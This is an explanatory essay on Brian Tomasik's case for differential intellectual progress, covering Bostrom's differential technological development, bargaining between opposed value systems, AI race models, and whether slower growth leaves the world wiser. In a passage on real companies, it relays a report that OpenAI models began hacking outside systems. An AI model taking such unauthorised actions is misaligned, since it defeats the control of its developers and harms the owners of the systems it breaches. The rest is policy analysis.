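# Brian Tomasik's case for differential intellectual progress

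## What differential intellectual progress means and where the idea came from

Differential intellectual progress is the idea that intellectual work that makes the world safer should advance ahead of work that makes it more dangerous. The idea grew out of debates about how to handle hazardous technologies and has mainly been applied to artificial intelligence. Brian Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extended it well beyond research, to education, culture and political institutions.

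Tomasik counts himself among the "suffering reducers", people whose main moral aim is to prevent suffering. He wrote the essay at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), a research group with the same priority. The center says he wrote it on 23 October 2013 and last updated it on 21 December 2015. The current text draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), so some of its arguments, such as the one against faster computer hardware, were added after 2013, the year usually given for the essay.

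Tomasik argues that fast technological development may give people extremely powerful tools, above all AI, before society has worked out how to use them well. He wants philosophy, social science, tolerance and institutions for cooperation to advance faster relative to engineering. The essay opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Tomasik uses "wisdom" loosely, without defining it, for the knowledge, philosophical sophistication, tolerance and institutions that help people use power well. He calls the change "positive-sum" in the title because he thinks people with very different goals for the future would all gain from it. He expects AI to control the future unless some catastrophe comes first, so he thinks the rest of his broad programme matters ultimately through its influence on AI.

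### Changing the order of inventions

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) surveyed the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and asked what policy could do about them. He had little faith in bans. He thought that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that promises large profits, because the world has many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and many technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal to humanity if the ban covers tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment.

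People can influence how fast each technology arrives and, to some extent, which arrives first. Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In his most concrete example, biotechnology, he favors speeding up vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons and the vectors that carry them as long as possible. Both kinds of technology may arrive eventually, but the world is much safer if it has the vaccine before the weapon.

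In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that the timing of technologies matters even if every feasible one gets built sooner or later. Developing technologies in a good order can put a defence before the weapon it counters, or at least shorten the gap between them. Timing also determines what sort of society receives an invention, so if civilisation is slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions, delay has some value even when no particular defence is on the way. Bostrom mentioned this second reason almost in passing, but Tomasik's case relies on it heavily. Bostrom also conceded that where protection is far harder to build than the weapon, or where attack keeps its advantage forever, changing the order delays the problem without solving it.

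The principle doesn't settle which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth developing early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it sooner could help by providing policy advice and shortening the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. Tomasik, who works from a principle derived from this one, wants more time before powerful AI arrives. I think they disagree mostly on two empirical questions, which are how the dangers of AI compare with the dangers it could remove, and whether society improves while it waits.

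### From technology to ideas, and from risk to suffering

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened Bostrom's idea in their 2012 chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which discusses the possibility that AI might advance very rapidly to superintelligence. They argued that a good outcome depends on getting the right technologies in the right order, and also on solving certain problems in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and value theory (the study of what is worth wanting) before anyone creates such an AI. Michael Aird quotes this argument in *Differential progress / intellectual progress / technological development* (2020), a guide to the vocabulary that he wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis.

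Someone who has to decide what a very powerful machine will aim at, and how it will choose among its options, may badly need results in decision theory, which are not technologies in the ordinary sense. So Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", which includes Bostrom's proposal as a special case. For AI, this means that work on safety, including philosophical work, should outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman AI people build is safe.

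Tomasik quotes this definition and adds that he would personally replace "risk" with "suffering". The change matters a good deal, though he gives it only one sentence and remarks that the general idea is clear. Bostrom's existential risks are outcomes in which humanity dies out or loses its potential. A future could avoid all of them and still be terrible to someone whose goal is to reduce suffering. Tomasik worries that an AI's own computations may include scientific simulations whose inhabitants can feel, or "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that can themselves suffer. An AI that served its makers faithfully and kept humanity safe might run many of both. Safety work in Muehlhauser and Salamon's sense therefore reduces suffering only if somebody also thinks to protect these minds, and Tomasik expects that developers in a hurry are less likely to do so.

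Tomasik also extended the idea beyond the solvable research problems that Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind. He recommends liberal-arts education, public forums that introduce people to unfamiliar ways of seeing the world, and international political structures that would let countries work on AI together. He admits that many of his suggestions are graduation-speech clichés. Much of this work, such as having students read David Hume, spreads existing knowledge without adding to it. Tomasik still counts it as progress because scientists, policymakers and voters will all help decide what happens, and he thinks people who know more ways of looking at the world are more likely to consider how their actions affect everyone else.

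### Three terms and three cases

By 2020 effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, were using the terms differential technological development, differential intellectual progress and differential progress, often without explaining how they differed. Aird proposed nesting them. Differential progress is the widest, and means putting developments of any kind that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it. Differential intellectual progress is the part of differential progress that works through what people know, and differential technological development is the part of differential intellectual progress that works through technology. "Progress" here means any fairly lasting change, good or bad, so the spread of nationalism could count. Aird would have preferred "development" in all three terms, but thought it was a little late for him to choose them.

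Somebody learns something in almost any activity, so under this scheme, all progress could count as intellectual. When a reader raised this problem in the comments, Aird proposed a test based on what had to happen between the action and its result. If somebody had to learn something for the result to follow, the case is intellectual. If a technology had to change, it is technological as well.

Vaccine research reduces the danger from a pandemic by producing a new or better vaccine. Because it requires a change in technology, it falls under all three terms. Work on decision theory helps only if it improves someone's understanding, but it doesn't require a new device, so it is intellectual but not technological.

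Suppose a campaigner persuades people who already know what democracy is, but don't have it, to want it, either with a rousing speech or by making democracy look like something admirable people support. On Aird's test this is differential progress but not differential intellectual progress, because although the listeners learn that the speech was good, that isn't why they now want democracy. The case would be intellectual if the campaigner first had to explain democracy to people who had never heard of it. Real reforms mix the two, since somebody has to draw the constituencies and choose between a president and a parliament, and Aird accepts that such cases are borderline. He uses democracy to illustrate the concept and doesn't claim that it actually reduces risk.

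Aird concludes that Tomasik's essay is really about differential progress, which is broader than differential intellectual progress. I think he is right about most of the essay. Long stretches deal with trade, peace, democracy and economic growth, none of which is mainly a matter of what people know. The advice on education fits the narrower title well enough.

Aird doesn't discuss a further mismatch. All three of his definitions depend on risk, by which he chiefly means catastrophic and existential risk, so he can distinguish differential progress from doing good in general. Funding bednets, for example, may be an excellent thing to do because it saves infants now, without being differential progress. Replacing "risk" with "suffering" removes most of that distinction, because to a suffering reducer anything that lowers suffering on balance is good. Tomasik's version still differs from "do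 good" because he separately claims that, in the long run, everything matters through AI.

### Technology as a whole

Bostrom's original proposal compares technologies only with one another. A government could use it to decide to fund diagnostics ahead of some riskier line of biology, but not to judge whether technology as a whole is moving too fast. This limit was largely intentional. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry explains that Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology across the board. Technologies can lower risk as well as raise it, so policy should treat them differently. Bostrom also praised peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper, but he listed them separately, as beneficial developments "outside technology".

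Tomasik compares progress in institutions and moral attitudes with progress in technology, which lets him claim that technology is too far ahead. If every technology, defensive or offensive, advanced twice as fast for the next twenty years while institutions and moral attitudes kept their present pace, inventions would still arrive in the same order. Bostrom in 2002 called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, at least as a first approximation, so his concept gives little ground for objecting. On Tomasik's view, the world would lose something important because it would have half as much time to prepare for the same inventions. Aird also notes that the original concept couldn't have captured this concern.

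Tomasik is cautious about whether this idea is true. His summary proposes, as a rule of thumb, that advancing technology "may be net negative", with plenty of exceptions. Later he lists faster technology among the areas where it is unclear whether the net effect is good or bad, and points out that the Internet helped spread wisdom by making Wikipedia possible. This is weaker than the claim in the summary, so someone who reads only the summary will think the essay supports a bolder claim than it does.

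Someone can also think technology is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. Bostrom in 2019 called a general halt "exceedingly unpromising" because it would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere, and permanent stagnation would in his view be an existential catastrophe. Tomasik asks for much less, and most of his suggestions would speed up wisdom and leave engineers alone. Aird also tentatively prefers that route, since people like technology and funding and tend to push back when someone tries to take them away. Only Tomasik's version can express the view that technology as a whole is moving too fast, but that view is probably also the hardest to act on, since the commercial pressure that made Bostrom doubt bans on single technologies must be stronger against any attempt to slow all of them.

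Bostrom's usage later moved in the same direction. By 2019 he was using "technology" in its broadest sense, which included institutional designs, ideologies, concepts and memes. According to the EA Forum entry, this makes differential technological development roughly equivalent to differential progress, and it could include the spread of democracy. The broad sense brings Bostrom closer to Tomasik, but it is less clear. If wisdom is a kind of technology, saying that technology is outrunning wisdom requires going back to the narrow meaning, which is the one Tomasik uses.

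The narrower idea has entered science policy. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommended it to research funders and regulators. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed it and cited low-emission technologies as proof that managing the timing of technologies can work. In Britain, Richard Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* makes it one step in a plan for governments and funders to get defensive technologies built first. Both halves of Bostrom's biotechnology example had close counterparts in Washington in 2026. A biodefence commission urged investment in AI-enabled diagnostics and medical countermeasures in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. In July, the White House released a policy for stopping high-risk life sciences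 research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

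## Would a wiser and slower world benefit people with opposed values?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik explains the "positive-sum" of his title as "Pareto-improving", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This is a demanding standard, since a single losing faction is enough to break it. He relaxes it a little by counting benefits "in expectation", meaning averaged over the ways things might turn out. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

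1. Developers who race to build powerful AI first neglect safety and ignore what everyone else wants.
2. A slower, more reflective world has more time to agree on what AI should do, and more skill at reaching agreements.
3. Each side can expect more from a compromise than from a contest in which the winner takes everything.
4. Every value system therefore gains, including that of the suffering reducers.

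Tomasik worked out the third premise in most detail, so it is the easiest place to start.

### What each side gets from a compromise

In Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), two movements compete to control the first AI with general abilities. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the animal suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that eliminates most wild habitat. The winner can impose its values on the whole future. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value for each is 50.

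Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They also promise to keep some of every species, and to add robot animals and simulated wildlife that don't suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then get roughly 60% of what it wants for certain, instead of a gamble worth 50%.

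The deal works because each side loses much less from some concessions than from others. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − x²/100 points when the welfarists get x. The ecologists lose only 4 points when the welfarists gain their first 20, but they lose 36 when the welfarists gain their last 20, because by then only the animals the ecologists care about most remain. The two sides do equally well at about 62 points each. If every point one side gained took exactly one point from the other, equal shares would be 50 each, which is no better than fighting.

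Both sides can gain from compromise even when one is stronger. Tomasik gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning and applies John Nash's bargaining rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The ecologists end up with about 88 and the welfarists with about 34, compared with the 80 and 20 they would expect from fighting. Power still decides most of the outcome, as Tomasik admits, so a small group like the suffering reducers can't expect a large share. He thinks they may not need one, because they mostly want other people to use algorithms that don't suffer. Those algorithms may use only slightly more resources, and the suffering reducers could compensate others by giving up resources that they had some chance of controlling.

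All this depends on diminishing returns, where each extra bit of control adds less value than the one before. Tomasik's counterexample is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If the agent wins all the available matter, M, it can build a brain worth M². An even chance of winning is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half of the matter is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4, so the agent would rather fight for all the matter than split it. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

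Two sides with constant returns can still trade if they need different things, for example if one wants planets for metal and the other wants stars for energy. If they want the same resources for incompatible purposes, they have nothing to trade. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that if a paperclip maker had a two-thirds chance of defeating a staple maker, both would be indifferent between fighting and dividing everything two to one.

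The third premise is therefore true of many pairs of values but not all. Even the agent with the enormous brain has a reason to avoid a careless race, though Tomasik doesn't discuss it. If racing makes it more likely that the AI will serve nobody, the rivals could build it carefully together and then draw lots for control. Each would keep its chance of total victory and face less risk of disaster. This works as long as every side prefers a fair lottery to an uncontrolled AI, which some suffering reducers may not.

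### Why good compromises often fail

The political scientist James Fearon argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war, with terms that roughly reflect each side's chance of winning. Tomasik cites this result and asks why people fight anyway. One of his examples is a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which charities for and against gun control would cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support, leaving the political balance unchanged. Tomasik had never heard of an organisation that did this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or that donors may care more about showing their allegiance than about changing policy. These campaigners already live in stable democracies with enforceable contracts, so their failure to make such deals casts some doubt on the second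 premise.

Enforcement would be much harder with AI. A faction that controls the future and has no opponents has no outside reason to keep its promises. One suggestion in Tomasik's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013) is to change what people want. If the ecologists and the welfarists both came to care half about ecosystems and half about animal suffering, whoever won would carry out roughly the deal the two sides would have negotiated, without anyone having to enforce it.

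This gives the tolerance and liberal education that Tomasik recommends a specific role in the argument. But each side should welcome the blending of values only if the blend roughly matches the balance of power, and some religious groups discourage close contact with outsiders because they expect to lose members. A group that wants to keep its values unchanged could reasonably see this sort of wisdom as a loss.

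### Two cases where one side loses

Tomasik gives two counterexamples to his own conclusion. In one, the only people on Earth are Stone Age tribes. One tribe loves untouched nature, and another wants to develop the land. As long as neither tribe knows how to develop it, the nature lovers get their way by default. If both tribes become wiser, development becomes possible, even if the nature lovers gain more wisdom than the other tribe. Both tribes then have more resources, but the nature lovers are worse off by their own values.

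He replies that the example is somewhat misleading, because wisdom also helps people cooperate. Without it, the developers might start a war and win, and the nature lovers would lose everything. Wiser tribes might instead agree on modest development with protected areas, which both would prefer to the risk of war. This reply works only if war was already a danger, because in the original story the nature lovers had the equivalent of 100 for certain, and no compromise can improve on that.

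Tomasik can fairly say that powerful technology is coming anyway, so nobody today has a safe status quo to lose. But suffering reducers are partly in the nature lovers' position, because many of them fear that colonising space would multiply suffering and would prefer that humanity never did it. Tomasik notices this problem when he discusses surveillance and stronger government, which he thinks would probably make space colonisation more likely by preventing catastrophes.

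His other counterexample is disaster shelters, which would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. Many altruists support them because they want humanity to spread into space. Tomasik expects suffering reducers like him would oppose them, because shelters make colonisation more likely without making it more humane. Suppose the work done on shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. With 10 supporters and 1 opponent, the net effort is 9. If education multiplies both groups by a hundred, the net effort becomes 1,000 − 100 = 900. The ratio of supporters to opponents hasn't changed, but the suffering reducers face a hundred times as much work they consider harmful.

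Tomasik calls shelters a clear exception and hopes there aren't many others. He is optimistic because he thinks about fractions of the population, which decide elections. Where the total amount of work matters, the same arithmetic applies to any project that most altruists like and suffering reducers dislike. A bargain could fix this if the 100 opponents dropped their opposition in return for help with safeguards against suffering in space. But education doesn't produce that bargain by itself, and the suffering reducers are worse off until somebody makes it. The claim that every value system gains is too strong. Tomasik retreats to saying that wisdom is "usually" positive-sum for "many factions", which is easier to defend.

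### Does racing make AI more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in the same month as Tomasik's essay, treats the first premise formally by modelling a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

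When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, or full safety if that value is at least 1. If μ = 1 and there are two bitter rivals (e = 1), both choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

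More information usually raises the risk. If the two bitter rivals learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. Teams that know they are weak cut corners to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival does the same to stay ahead. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, extra teams lower the risk because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

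The model supports the first premise, provided that the first AI settles everything and that skimping on safety always helps a team win. It doesn't include time, so it doesn't show that a later AI would be safer. It most strongly supports Tomasik's wish to reduce hostility. The result about information fits his case less well, because he wants governments to be more open with one another so that they can verify agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust these agreements depend on, so the two considerations conflict.

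Bostrom had argued that competing teams wouldn't share what they learned about controlling AI. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Tomasik pointed out that they also wouldn't share what they learned about making it more capable, which would slow everyone down. He couldn't tell which effect was larger. He also thought that arms races generally speed up innovation, so rivalry would delay AI only if the loss of sharing outweighed the extra effort.

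Evidence from real companies is weaker than the theory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Tomasik predicted this kind of neglect, but the case doesn't establish that fear of losing a race caused it. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make "confident safety decisions", so commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns.

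### What if only some people slow down?

If careful people slow down and reckless people don't, the reckless are more likely to build AI first. Tomasik agrees that this could make matters worse, but says he wants reflection to spread to all parties in all countries. That is more a condition on his proposal than a defence of it, because anyone promoting reflection will reach some people before others.

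In the race model, the problem seems to depend partly on what rivals know. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but it can be calculated from their assumptions. The two bitter rivals each start with a safety level of one half. If one switches to full safety and the other changes nothing, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the other team knows about the switch and adjusts, it has less need to take risks and raises its own safety level to about 0.82. The risk of disaster then falls to about 12%, and the careful team also does better than in the original race. A visible and credible commitment to safety can therefore be worth making alone, at least in a model this simple.

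Tomasik makes a similar argument about the United States and China. He accepts that China might gain more control over the future if only the United States slowed down. This could be slightly worse, he thinks, because China cares less about animal welfare and has a more authoritarian government. But he guesses that this harm is very small compared with the harm from faster technology everywhere. Most non-military technology crosses borders anyway, and the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so a slower America would put less pressure on other countries. He adds that China could reach America's level of humane concern within a few decades.

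The last point helps only if powerful AI is decades away. The rest depends on how much worse Chinese control would be. Tomasik also believes that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world, so someone who sees a large moral difference between the two governments will care a lot about who wins, and his guess gives them little reason to change their minds.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives reasons against racing to build superintelligence that don't require the American and Chinese governments to be morally similar. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it or steal from it. To give such an advantage, the technology would probably have to improve extremely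 fast, which would make it harder to control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to threaten American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, their description implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table appears to swap these numbers. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too.

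The payoffs are invented, and another of their examples gives the opposite result. Suppose American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build one if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. Inspections that brought the risk from China below 10% would reverse the decision, so the outcome depends almost entirely on verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That difference is harder to believe in when a leading developer like OpenAI also sells personal assistants.

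The broadest objection is that economic competition and power politics will overwhelm any change in people's ideals. Tomasik grants that much of the future is out of anyone's control, but argues that politicians still make some choices of their own, that ideas influence the voters and donors who constrain them, and that the founders of the major religions changed history in ways that weren't inevitable. These examples show that ideas can have large effects, but not that ideas about restraint survive a contest for military advantage.

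The history of arms control is more relevant. Tomasik cites Ted Greenwood, who in 1986 found no agreement that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to build. Greenwood later judged the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it too restricted one application of a known technology and did not limit development. Tomasik also points to more encouraging examples, such as the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. He thinks the best hope may be some form of global unification, since a world government with a monopoly on military development would have nobody to race against.

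### Who is racing in 2026

In 2013 Tomasik thought powerful militaries were unlikely to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. He expected the US military to confiscate it from Google or Facebook at some point, if the military wasn't already secretly ahead. Overall, he thought governments would quite likely end up controlling AI development or at least working closely with Google.

Private companies still lead AI development in late 2026, and the American government has mainly asked them for promises. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but the companies police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei,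 the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed it but called it only "a start".

Tomasik's prediction could still come true, since he set no date. For now the world is closer to the situation that worried him more, a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, who might find coordination impossible. He thought a race between governments could easily be preferable. The accord shows that rival companies can at least sign a common document. Companies may also dislike one another less than hostile states do. But in the no-information version of the race model, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so six teams run the same risk as two teams with three times the enmity.

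Governments are also talking to each other. After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his statement and noted that the two countries were still competing for supremacy in AI.

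These agreements might prevent an accident from turning into a war, which would be valuable to almost anyone. The one on military decisions resembles the missile treaty that Greenwood discussed, because it restricts a use of the technology but not its development. Neither country has promised to build AI more slowly, so the agreements provide little of the extra time that Tomasik's second premise requires.

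## Does slower growth leave the world wiser when AI arrives?

A slower economy might provide that time without a treaty, since economic growth brings technological growth. But growth also promotes things Tomasik wants. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay he mentions trade, which makes people more sympathetic to other nationalities and wars less likely, as well as democracy, stability and more room for reflection. He thinks these benefits depend on how rich the world is, not on how fast it is getting richer. He says it is uncontroversial that a richer world will be more reflective, and asks whether the world would be more reflective at a given level of wealth and technology if it got there slowly.

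Tomasik offers two analogies. Crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects. In simulated annealing, a search method, a computer tries random changes to a solution and accepts fewer of the changes that make it worse as a setting called the temperature falls. Lowering the temperature slowly gives better solutions. Both analogies compare a slow and a fast route to the same endpoint, so they show that speed alone can affect the result. But slow-growing crystals have fewer defects because misplaced atoms have time to move somewhere better, whereas a society that spends longer at one level of technology might either correct its mistakes or get used to them.

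He also imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts they could have matched the wisdom the real world gained over the following centuries. With less philosophy, worse politics and worse social norms, they would have made worse decisions about AI.

This is a good argument against extreme haste, but it is less helpful for choosing between 2% and 4% growth. It also relies on improvements that may have come from growth rather than from waiting. If Europe had not grown richer since the Middle Ages, it might not have become much wiser. Wealth and wisdom rose together over those centuries, so their effects are hard to separate. Tomasik concedes that growth may explain part of the trend towards peace.

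### What determines when AI arrives

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI arrives when the world economy has doubled in size. That takes 35 years at 2% growth and 17.7 years at 4%. If wisdom rises by the same amount each year in both worlds, the slower world will have gained about twice as much by the time AI arrives. The faster world would be wiser only if growth nearly doubled its yearly gain. If growth raised the yearly gain by half, the faster world would have the equivalent of about 26.5 years of ordinary improvement, compared with 35 in the slower world. So evidence that growth makes people more tolerant isn't enough to show that faster growth is better.

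The example assumes that wisdom is rising. Tomasik notes the counterargument that conditions are pretty good now and might get worse, for instance through another cold war. If wisdom were falling, the slower-growing world would be less wise when AI arrives, because the decline would have gone on for longer.

Now suppose AI arrives in 35 years whatever the economy does. The world will then be about four times as rich as today at 4% growth, but only twice as rich at 2%. If growth makes the world even slightly wiser, faster growth will leave it wiser when AI arrives, because slower growth wouldn't delay AI.

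Tomasik also considers a world in which AI arrives after a fixed total of accumulated output. Suppose the total is 50 times today's yearly output. With no growth, the world takes 50 years to reach it. With continuous growth of 2%, it takes about 35 years, but the world is twice as rich at the end. Growth leaves the world wiser if wisdom depends only on wealth, while stagnation does if wisdom depends only on time. If it depends on both, growth leaves the world wiser when the doubling of wealth adds more wisdom than the 15 lost years would have.

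### The debate of 2013 and 2014

In 2013 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a world with 1% growth would be more likely than one with 4% growth to build safe AI before unsafe AI. He would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. He expected safety research to need a long series of insights that build on each other, so adding people wouldn't speed it up much. Unsafe AI seemed easier to assemble from pieces that many teams could develop at once, and more likely to benefit from raw computing power. A richer world has more teams and more computing power, so he thought growth would help unsafe AI more. This reasoning had little to do with tolerance or institutions.

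Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or avoid chances to promote growth, and he was reluctant to publish his own ideas for promoting it. He wasn't suggesting that anyone try to slow the world economy, which he thought would be risky and have very little effect.

To continue the invented example, suppose safe AI requires ten insights in sequence, and each takes three years however many people work on it. All ten would take 30 years, which is less than the 35 years that 2% growth allows but more than the 17.7 years under faster growth.

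Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, replied that growth should make research more sequential. Unless the population grows too, a richer economy means each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence the work that several would otherwise have split, each starting with no knowledge of the subject. If growth cut the time for each insight to a year and a half, all ten insights would take 15 years and meet the earlier deadline.

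Their dispute depends on whether growth speeds up thinking as much as it speeds up everything else. Grace's examples included robotic cars, which would give researchers more hours to work. But the number of hours that can be freed up is limited, and doubling the economy doesn't obviously make anyone come up with ideas twice as fast. Grace thought it was not obvious that thinking would lag behind, and that even if it did, this would be a different argument from Yudkowsky's.

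More recent work supports part of Yudkowsky's reasoning. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) pointed out that doubling the inputs to research need not double progress, because two teams may do the same work. That applies to research in general, but Yudkowsky's argument also required safety research to suffer from this problem more than other AI research does, and neither side had measurements of that.

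Other people doubted that growth has much influence on AI. Tomasik quotes a commenter called Kawoomba, who argued that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other effect could outweigh growth. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. The researcher Carl Shulman told Tomasik that progress in AI may be only weakly related to the economy. If slower growth caused wars that set off an AI arms race, it would bring AI sooner.

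The figures since then fit Shulman's view. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. No national economy has grown nearly that fast. If AI progress is only loosely tied to economic growth, slow growth is less attractive. For example, if raising growth from 2% to 4% brought AI forward only from 35 years to 32, faster growth would need to raise the yearly gain in wisdom by only about 9% for the world to be just as wise when AI arrived.

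Growth could also affect how carefully companies build AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that giving each competing firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of general AI, but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster.

### Speed and direction

In a 2014 essay on progress and prosperity, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the direction of progress matters far more for the long run than its speed, because growth has to end eventually. He cited a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson: if the economy grew at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as all of modern society. People in the distant future will therefore live in a world where progress has already ended, whether it is fast or slow today. If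 somebody had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, life would have been much better for a century, but later events would have been the same, just 100 years earlier.

Christiano thought that people create almost all the dangers that could permanently ruin the future, and that faster progress brings these dangers forward at almost the same rate as it improves people's ability to cope with them. He therefore considered differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as intellectual progress overall. He found this conclusion painful because he also believed that society underrates how much growth helps people over the next few generations.

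Christiano and Tomasik both distinguish the effects of being rich from the effects of getting rich quickly. Christiano treats faster progress as roughly neutral, while Tomasik's rule of thumb is that advancing technology may be net negative. Much of this disagreement comes from what each imagines speeding up. Christiano's "progress" includes social progress as well as economic and technological progress. If all three went twice as fast, wisdom would grow twice as fast too, so AI would arrive sooner but the world would be just as wise when it did. Tomasik would have little reason to object to that, but he expects technology to outpace wisdom because some wisdom comes with time and not with wealth.

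Tomasik and Christiano may disagree less than this suggests. In reply to a reader, Christiano guessed that progress in the hard sciences is on average a net negative for differential progress, and that progress in the social sciences is a net positive. Tomasik makes almost the same distinction, although he views pure natural science more favorably.

Some economists have also shifted their attention from the speed of progress to its direction. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) describes extinction risk as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Markets reward dangerous capability more, so the lecture recommends changing the mix of innovations and the institutions that govern them.

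### The case for faster growth

Most of the benefits Tomasik lists come from wealth, so they don't settle whether growth should be faster or slower. He reports two arguments about growth itself. A friend told him that the investor Peter Thiel considers growth important for cooperation, because everyone can gain in a growing economy, while in a stagnant one people can gain mainly at each other's expense. Shulman observed that both prosperity and growth in income per person are associated with liberal values, stable democracy and peace. An association doesn't show which causes which, and neither argument includes an estimate of the effect's size. If AI arrives at a fixed level of output, the effect has to be very large for faster growth to leave the world wiser.

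Tomasik finds examples on both sides. A government with a tight budget might skip risk analysis as a luxury, but a poorer Russia might welcome disarmament agreements because it would struggle to pay for weapons. Growth in poor countries might encourage democracy and support for global institutions, or might give more countries the means to join an arms race.

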